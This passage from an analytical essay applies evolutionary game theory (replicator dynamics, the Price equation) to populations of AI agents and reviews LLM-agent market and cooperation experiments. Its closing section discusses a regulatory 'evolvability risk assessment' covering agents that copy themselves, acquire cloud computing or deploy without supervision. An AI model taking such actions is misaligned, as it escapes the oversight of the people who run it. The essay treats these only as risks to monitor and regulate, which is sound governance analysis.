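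Under the fastest proportional imitation, one unit of time is five reviews per user, so the critical delay is about 16 reviews. If users review their agents monthly, their information would have to be 16 months old to reach that delay. None of the five Claude models above lasted that long, so users would be choosing based on the results of models that no longer run. If users review their agents weekly, the information would only have to be about four months old, which is much more plausible.

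#### A delay that doesn't cause oscillation

Alboszta and Miękisz compare this with a biological delay, in which offspring join the population some time after their parents played. The mixture is then stable for any length of delay. The equivalent for AI agents is a market in which old agents leave at a steady rate, whatever their design, and companies replace them with copies they ordered earlier in proportion to payoffs.

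The reason is that each batch of new copies is closer to the stable mixture than the population was when companies ordered the batch, and never overshoots that mixture. In Alboszta and Miękisz's example, each design earns 1 against the other and 0 against itself. If 90 per cent of agents had design A when companies placed their orders, A earned 0.1 on average and B earned 0.9. Multiplying each design's share by its average payoff gives 0.09 for both, so the batch is half A and half B, which is the stable mixture.

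A delay in delivery can be harmless where old information would cause oscillations, but this depends on how agents leave the population. If a company replaces one design directly with the other, a lag between its decision and the switch leads to the same equation near $x^*$ as old information does, and can cause the same oscillations. Retirement dates bring a market closer to the biological model, because they remove agents regardless of payoff.

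#### Where delay matters for source-reading programs

No two of the five programs form a stable mixture of this kind, but readers that make mistakes can form one with CooperateBot. If readers misjudge CooperateBot 4 per cent of the time and other programs 12 per cent of the time, a mixture of about 85 per cent readers and 15 per cent CooperateBots is stable, and DefectBot can't invade it. But the payoffs are so similar that $m$ is only about 0.09, and the critical delay is about 129 units of time. With monthly reviews, that is more than 50 years, so old information is very unlikely to cause oscillations.

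Strict equilibria avoid the problem for a different reason. In a population of CliqueBots, a rare newcomer scores about 2 points less than the residents, as it did at any earlier time when it was rare. Old and current results therefore both favour CliqueBot. Its share rises towards 100 per cent and can't overshoot, so it doesn't oscillate.

Delay can still matter when a large block of agents changes at once. In the example of the vendor with 60 per cent of agents, suppose users rely on two-month-old results from a pilot in which hardly anyone ran the new clique. In those results, the new clique earns 1 and the old one earns 3. If users review their agents monthly and the vendor's customers are free to leave, the new clique falls from 60 to about 40 per cent in two months. It has therefore lost its majority by the time users see results from after the release. It then dies out, although it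 would have won if everyone had seen current payoffs.

### Retraining as learning

An agent's strategy can also change when its developer retrains it, without anyone copying a design. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between parents and their copies. Retraining would count in the second part, which the replicator equation lacks.

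Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied what happens when two agents can predict each other's moves and learn from their payoffs. They played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, and adjusted their strategies after each game. Each strategy consisted of four probabilities:

- the probability of predicting the opponent's move before choosing;
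- the probability of cooperating without a prediction;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting defection.

An agent that almost always predicts, and cooperates unless it predicts defection, is an $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot. Like that program, each agent had to skip the prediction at least once in 1,000 games on average.

Simple learners adjusted their probabilities in the direction that would have raised their payoff against the opponent's current strategy. They always ended up defecting against each other, although FairBot's strategy was available to them. Hutter then started two simple learners close to that strategy, with the first three probabilities at about 95 per cent and the last at 5 per cent. They cooperated for a few hundred steps before cooperation began to break down.

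The cause is similar to the one in conclusion 4. Cooperating unconditionally gets a slightly higher payoff against an opponent that is almost a FairBot, because even an occasional defection provokes retaliation. The learners therefore make fewer predictions and become more like CooperateBots, until their opponents can get a higher payoff by defecting. In conclusion 4, CooperateBots enter a population of FairBots by chance, but here each learner moves towards CooperateBot because doing so raises its payoff.

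Hutter also tested learners that account for how their own changes will affect the opponent's next adjustment. Two of these usually learned to cooperate from random starting points, with average payoffs of about 29 out of 30. When they started near FairBot, they were still cooperating after 1,000 steps. So predicting each other was enough for cooperation only when the agents also anticipated each other's learning.

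Even this kind of learning did not always help. Hutter also used the game of chicken, in which the worst outcome for both players is mutual defection, where neither gives way. Some learners manoeuvred their opponents into giving way, but certain versions of the method led to mutual defection.

Hutter's agents are far simpler than language models, and the more sophisticated learners need to know their opponent's probabilities and how it will adjust them. Companies with closed models don't share this information. A company that retrains its agent on records of past deals, and rewards whatever earned the most, is closer to the simple learner. Several rounds of retraining might weaken a FairBot-like rule even if the agent has never met a DefectBot. The company could prevent this by keeping the rule in code that training doesn't change.

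Hutter notes that simple learners end up defecting even when the game is repeated and they can respond to past moves. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes a different kind of learner, which keeps a running score for each move in each situation and usually picks the move with the highest score. Pairs of these learners reach high levels of cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they give enough weight to both past experience and future payoffs. If they neglect either, cooperation can collapse. So even between companies that deal with each other regularly, the effect of retraining may depend on the learning method.

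### When a new model changes the payoffs

Replacing a model can change how well a strategy does, even if the user gives the same instructions. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) looked for such changes between generations of models. The study took a 2025 experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o and repeated it with four newer models, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words, then translated them into Python. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then used a Moran process to simulate populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, until one attitude had taken over. He ran the simulation 500 times for each condition. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won.

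| Starting population and prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third aggressive, direct prompt | 4% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| One-third aggressive, model revises its strategies | 16% | 23% | 19% | 4% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, direct prompt | 36% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, model revises its strategies | 50% | 59% | 49% | 28% |
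| Two-thirds aggressive, direct prompt, 10% of moves flipped at random | 41% | 60% | 59% | 52% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that Claude's basic tendency to cooperate has hardly changed between generations, and that a model's provider predicts outcomes better than its generation does. The first row supports the claim about Claude. But when two-thirds of the population started out aggressive, aggression won only about a third as often with the newer Claude and GPT models as with their predecessors. When the models revised their strategies, or when some moves were random, the newer Claude did worse than the old one. So outcomes can change a lot between generations, and the direction of the change depends on the conditions.

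A model's provider isn't a very reliable guide either. Under the first row's conditions, aggression won 2 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from Google. Each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences in programming skill may explain some of the results.

The comparison between generations combines two studies, and the earlier one probably used only 100 runs per condition. Some gaps are too large for so few runs to explain, but a different set of 75 strategies from the same model might have given different results. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites Willis and colleagues as finding that newer models make outcomes worse. Their simulation of 512 users can't show whether this is true, because it compares models from different companies rather than successive generations.

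The payoffs changed too. With the direct prompt, aggressive strategies from ChatGPT-4o earned an average of 1.81 points per round, compared with about 1.05 for those from GPT-5.4 Mini. None of these strategies reads its opponent's code, but a new model could change the payoffs of source-reading agents in the same way. For example, if a new model cuts readers' error rate from 12 to 2 per cent, the share they need to gain on DefectBots falls from about 8 per cent to about 1 per cent. Readers with a 5 per cent share would be dying out before the update and spreading after it, even if no user switched designs.

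Predictions from a fixed payoff table are therefore more reliable for fast changes than for slow ones. With monthly reviews, DefectBot takes roughly the lifetime of one model to grow to half of a population of CooperateBots. FairBot takes 21 years to rise among DefectBots. If models continue to last 12 to 14 months, developers will replace them about 20 times in that period, and any of those replacements could change the payoffs.

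## Testing for selection in experiments and records

Suppose agents across a market cooperate less this year than last. Users may have left cooperative designs because other designs earned more, which is selection. The decline could also be due to chance. People who copied an agent may have tended to edit its prompt in a less cooperative direction, or a developer may have retrained a popular model. The replicator equation covers only selection, so applying it to deployed agents requires estimating how much of a change selection caused.

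### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Divide the agents into groups, such as the customers of different vendors, and write:

- $x_i$ for vendor $i$'s share of the agents at the start;
- $z_i$ for how often its agents cooperate at the start, and $\bar z$ for the average over all agents;
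- $g_i$ for its growth factor, which is its new share divided by its old one;
- $\Delta z_i$ for the change in its agents' cooperation rate over the period.

The change in the average is then

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(g, z) + \mathrm{E}(g\,\Delta z),$$

where the covariance and the average on the right weight each vendor by its starting share. The covariance works out as $\sum_i x_i g_i z_i - \bar z$, and it is positive when the more cooperative vendors grow faster. This is the selection term. The other term, $\sum_i x_i g_i\,\Delta z_i$, is called the transmission term and contains every change within the vendors' own agents.

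The two terms come from subtracting the old average cooperation rate from the new one. Vendor $i$'s new share is $x_i g_i$ and its new cooperation rate is $z_i + \Delta z_i$, so the new average is $\sum_i x_i g_i (z_i + \Delta z_i)$.

In a hypothetical example, two vendors each have half of the market. The first vendor's agents cooperate at a rate of 0.8 and the second's at 0.4, so the average cooperation rate is 0.6. Their growth factors are 1.2 and 0.8, which changes their shares to 60 and 40 per cent. If nothing else changed, the average would rise to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$, so selection adds 0.04. But the first vendor also retrains its model, and its cooperation rate drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The transmission term is therefore $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (-0.1) = -0.06$, and the average ends at 0.58.

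Retraining lowered average cooperation even though selection favoured it. If each vendor had kept half of the market, the same retraining would have lowered the average further, to 0.55.

The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict what will happen next year. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's explanation that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, agrees that it makes no predictions but values it as a general definition of selection. The replicator equation does make predictions, because it also assumes that $\Delta z_i$ is zero and that growth depends only on payoffs in the game.

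#### What the two terms leave open

A positive selection term can arise by chance. If one of two vendors grows and the other shrinks for reasons unrelated to cooperation, the more cooperative one will still grow half the time. Gardner deals with this by using each parent's expected growth instead of its actual growth, but records contain only actual growth. Price ran into a similar problem. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he had turned to statistical tests of neutrality by 1973, and his equation helped little with them.

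The covariance also does not identify a cause. The first vendor may have grown because it cut its prices, and cooperation may have spread only because the cheaper agents happened to cooperate. To apply the replicator equation, we would need to know that the vendor grew because its agents earned more in the game.

The transmission term combines the effects of biased copying and redesign. Researchers can separate them by checking whether agents that nobody has copied also changed. If the first vendor retrained its model, all its agents changed at once. If its customers kept editing their copies in the same direction, only the copies differ, and the originals still cooperate 80 per cent of the time.

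The cooperation rate of a source-reading program such as FairBot depends on its opponents. If DefectBots go from 20 to 30 per cent of a FairBot's opponents and the rest are FairBots, its rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 without any change to its code. In the Price equation, this fall looks the same as the effect of the first vendor's retraining. Anyone measuring $z_i$ for such programs should therefore test them against a fixed set of opponents.

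#### Three causes of the same trend

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how little a trend reveals by itself. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. Songs became simpler and more predictable in three versions of the simulation:

- Singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who copied them without bias.
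- Learners chose their teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard.
- Singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs by more than enough to cancel this out.

The graphs of average song complexity look almost identical in all three versions, although selection favoured simple songs in the first, was absent from the second and favoured complicated songs in the third. We can tell the versions apart only from a record of who learned from whom.

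The speed at which a design spreads might help show how it spread. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a population that adapts only through selection with one whose members also learn and pass on what they learn. With selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Learning removes this dependence on the starting share. A rare design that takes over within weeks is therefore more likely to have spread through redesign or a vendor's release than through proportional imitation. But speed alone is not conclusive, because users who copy the top of a leaderboard can also make a rare design spread very quickly.

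### An experiment with a neutral control

In an experiment, researchers can switch selection off and see what still changes. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was asked to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

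Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a short piece of text) the agent wrote cost 1. A new agent replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. To make the new agent's prompt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

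The neutral condition had no payments. Each round, two random agents left, and their replacements got rewritten versions of random parents' prompts. This kept the copying and rewriting but gave no prompt an advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
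| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The payment rules explain the direction of both markets. To avoid losing money, an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time in the market that fined errors, and answer in 100 tokens or fewer in the market that charged for tokens. Most of the initial agents did neither, so they soon went bankrupt.

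Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, how payment worked. The agents could not work it out themselves, because they had no memory and received no feedback. Any response to the market therefore had to come from which prompts survived.

#### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points. With ten runs, neither this rise nor the rise in tokens was statistically significant ($p = 0.12$ for accuracy, after correction for multiple tests). But this is hardly evidence that rewriting has no bias. Claude may well tend to make prompts more elaborate, which would lead to longer working and more correct answers.

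The final accuracy in the market that fined errors was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so selection did raise it. We can't subtract 29 points from the total rise of 57 to get selection's part, because prompts were rewritten almost three times as often in the neutral condition. If the bias grows in proportion to the number of rewrites, it would account for about 11 of the 57 points. Tokens in that market didn't rise significantly more than in the neutral condition, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute their rise to selection.

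In the condition that charged for tokens, accuracy and token use both fell well below their starting levels, while both rose in the neutral condition. Selection had to overcome whatever bias the rewriting had, so this is the experiment's best evidence that selection alone can change how a population of agents behaves.

#### A trait that nobody priced

Accuracy fell sharply in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market had no rule about accuracy. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average accuracy and its average token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than the market. Accuracy and token use are what biologists call correlated traits, so selection on one also changes the other.

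The surviving prompts illustrate the mechanism. One from the market that charged for tokens begins "You are a silent calculator", while some from the other market include instructions to check calculations.

Reading an opponent's code also takes tokens, so a market that charges for tokens could favour agents that don't read, even if nobody intends to reward or punish cooperation. This is the case described earlier, in which the cost of reading lets CooperateBots outscore FairBots. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test it, but their result makes it more plausible.

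#### Counting lineages

Each replacement has one parent, so every agent in the last round descends from one of the 20 founders. Even in the neutral condition, only 6.7 founding lineages survived on average. Chance alone removed the other two-thirds, so the loss of most lineages in a market isn't evidence of selection.

The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at nearly the same rate as the neutral condition, so the two are easy to compare. The token market kept only 1.3 lineages on average, and in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The market that fined errors ended with 5.1 lineages, also fewer than the neutral condition, although it replaced far fewer agents.

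#### What the design builds in

The experiment guaranteed everything that evolution by selection requires, because the researchers' program removed bankrupt agents, copied prompts from profitable ones and had a model vary them. The results show what follows if a market works this way, but they can't show that any real market does. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm. They chose some settings, including the population size and the number of rounds, after a pilot, and used only one model and one kind of task.

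The main limitation for the five conclusions is that the agents play no game with each other. An agent's income depends only on its own answers, so each design's payoff $f_i$ in the replicator equation stays the same whatever the rest of the population is running. A prompt that does well when rare also does well when common, so there are no thresholds, no cliques and no defectors who need cooperators to exploit. Survival in this market is therefore not evidence about whether FairBots can invade DefectBots.

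### Cooperation over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game with each other, but without a neutral control. In their Donor Game, 12 agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so cooperation depends on reputation. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

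The theory of this game includes a result very similar to conclusion 4. Agents who give only to generous recipients earn the same as agents who give to everyone, as long as there are no free riders. Indiscriminate givers can therefore become common, and free riders can then exploit them.

Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of agents, five times for each of three models. After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and modified those strategies to write their own. Average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined slightly with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. This difference might reflect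 a threshold like the ones in earlier sections, though five runs are too few to establish it.

Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations for the differences between models. Claude agents may have started out more generous. They may also have been better at punishing free riders, which let generous agents survive and would be selection. Or new Claude agents may have written more generous strategies than the ones they read, which would be biased copying.

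Vallinder and Hughes looked for both selection and biased copying in the best run of each model. They found that selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. They call the effect quite weak, and the Claude count could be due to chance, since a fair coin tossed ten times lands heads at least six times about 38 per cent of the time. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that biased copying could therefore account for much of the difference between the two models.

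Pilgrim and colleagues give further reason to take this seriously, because prompts in their neutral condition appeared to change in a consistent direction when a model merely rewrote them. New agents in the Donor Game had much more information. They knew the rules and the survivors' scores, and they knew from the system prompt that the best-performing half would survive. Such an agent can reason about which strategy would do well, so its choice is closer to redesign than to a copying error.

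A neutral version of the Donor Game would choose the six survivors at random but still describe them as the best performers, and keep everything else the same. If donations among Claude agents still rose by about 4 per cent per generation, as they did in the best run, selection would not be needed to explain the rise. A second version could remove the scores and the sentence about survival, to see how much of the change comes from agents planning for selection.

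Even then, donations are a poor measure of strategy. Most of these agents give more to generous recipients, so a survivor will give more once its partners do, even if its strategy hasn't changed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed population, which would solve this problem just as a fixed set of opponents does for FairBot.

The study still shows that, under identical rules, whether a group of agents ends up cooperating can depend on the model. It can't show that payoffs selected the cooperative strategies. Testing the five conclusions would also require agents that can read each other's code, which neither experiment had.

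### Do better firms grow faster?

Economists have tested market selection in records of real firms for decades. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) tests a replicator-type equation, in which a firm gains market share if its productivity is above the industry average, against data on about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007.

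They first split each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms becoming more productive and the part that came from workers moving to firms that were already more productive. The Price equation makes a similar split but weights the terms slightly differently. For the two vendors above, their method would give 0.035 for selection and −0.055 for retraining. In the median industry, the shift of workers between firms accounted for 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the US, 6 per cent in the UK and −1 per cent in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from changes within firms.

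They then measured how well productivity predicts a firm's growth in sales, and found that it explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation, depending on the country. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms tended to grow in years when they became more productive, but a firm that was always more productive than its rivals grew hardly any faster. Under the replicator equation, such a firm should gain share year after year.

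Other studies also find a weak or irregular link between firms' performance and their growth. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) reports that efficient firms in Italy and France earned persistently higher profits but grew little or no faster than others. This is a problem for any model in which growth is proportional to payoff. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found that investment in fixed assets grew fastest at firms with middling productivity. If the same were true of agents, the replicator equation would sometimes be wrong even about the direction of change.

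Agents might still face stronger selection than factories do, because a software company can serve new customers almost at once, while a manufacturer has to build plants and hire people first. Dosi and colleagues also couldn't reliably identify firms that had closed, so they left out selection through closure, the kind that drove the market experiment, where bankrupt agents disappeared. But they expect the likely errors in their regressions to exaggerate the effect of productivity.

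Productivity reflects nearly everything a firm does, but it explains less than a fifth of the variation in growth. How an agent plays one kind of game is a much smaller part of its value to a customer, so it probably predicts growth less well than productivity does.

### What usage shares can show

The closest thing to a census of designs is data on which models people use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. According to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI, open-source models grew from a negligible share of tokens in 2024 to about 30 per cent in late 2025. By then, reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, made up more than half of all usage.

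Such a large rise is very unlikely to be neutral drift if many developers choose independently. But new models came out throughout the period, so the rise could be due to redesign as much as to users copying one another. The replicator equation also uses each model's share of games, and token shares exaggerate this for models that write a lot. If two models each play half of the games and one writes three times as many tokens per game, it will have 75 per cent of the tokens.

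The retention figures are more informative about how people choose. A model's early users tended to stay with it, while later groups left quickly. Under proportional imitation, a user's chance of switching depends on payoffs, not on when the user arrived. Early users may have stayed because the model was the first to do their task well, or because switching was too much trouble. In either case, a rival with a slightly higher payoff would have difficulty attracting them.

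None of this reveals which game strategy an agent uses. OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025) describes its analysis as based on metadata, the records that accompany each request. A developer could replace DefectBot with FairBot in an agent's code and keep the same model, and the model's share wouldn't change. More than half of the open-source traffic was also role-play, where an agent seldom has a deal to keep or break.

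#### Tests that use only shares

Researchers who study culture have tried to detect selection from shares or counts alone. One common test examines whether a variant's share rises or falls more consistently over time than expected by chance. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, warn that the test's result for a single word can depend on the analyst's choices, such as how to group the years. Weekly and monthly data on an AI model's share might likewise lead to different conclusions.

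Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network on simulated histories to label each time series as drift or selection. The network has only those two labels, so it would have to assign one of them even to a share that rose because a developer retrained the model.

Rankings that list only the most popular AI models could also hide a bias against new ones. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, calculated how many babies should receive each name if parents copied existing names at random. Popular names in Australia fitted the prediction, but rare ones did not, and a model in which parents avoid new names fitted the complete data. Similarly, a list of the ten most used AI models might look like the result of random copying even if customers systematically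 avoided unfamiliar models. Such avoidance would make it much harder for any new design to invade.

### What a field test would need

To test for selection on game strategies among deployed agents, researchers would need more than shares:

1. Test each vendor's agents against the same set of opponents at the start and end of a period. This gives $z_i$ and $\Delta z_i$.
2. Count the games each vendor's agents play, to get $x_i$ and $g_i$, and compute both terms of the Price equation.
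3. Reassign the growth factors among vendors at random many times, and see how often chance alone produces a selection term as large as the real one.
4. Find out whether payoffs in the game caused the growth, for example by showing some randomly chosen customers how their agents did in it and comparing how often they switch.

The third step requires enough vendors. With two, half of all reassignments give the same result as the data, so the test is useless. With ten equally large vendors, if the five most cooperative all grow by the same factor and the other five all shrink by the same factor, only 1 in 252 reassignments gives that result. The fourth step is the hardest because companies and their customers must cooperate.

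The first two steps have precedents outside biology. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the Price equation to measure selection in open online collaboration, where records show who changed what. Companies that run agents rarely publish such records.

#### Thresholds for evolvability

A proposal from Rana and Singh would produce some of the missing records. They want regulators to require an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers five properties:

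- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it has ways to vary them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement or market performance;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing or other outside resources.

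Developers of high-impact systems would also keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, merged models and settings. Those records would help to separate selection from redesign by showing which version came from which and what changed. To apply the Price equation, researchers would also need records of each version's use and its behaviour in games.

The thresholds that Rana and Singh list are mostly rules that a system either follows or breaks. For example, an agent may not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and developers must be able to revoke each variant. Rana and Singh set no numerical limit on how faithfully variants may copy each other or how strongly a market may select among them. One option would be to limit the size of the selection term relative to the transmission term, but the limit would have to allow for chance.

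One of their examples, Continual Harness, also shows why the selection and transmission terms need separating. In this system, an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. That is a reason to monitor the agent, but a single agent has no rivals for selection to act on, so all of its change would fall under transmission.

In the opposite case, the company described earlier copies its own agents in proportion to their payoffs, which lets DefectBots spread among CooperateBots. Its agents would show persistence, variation and selection but not self-copying. Rana and Singh don't specify how many of the five properties a system needs before regulators should act, so whether their assessment flagged this case would depend on how a regulator combined the answers.
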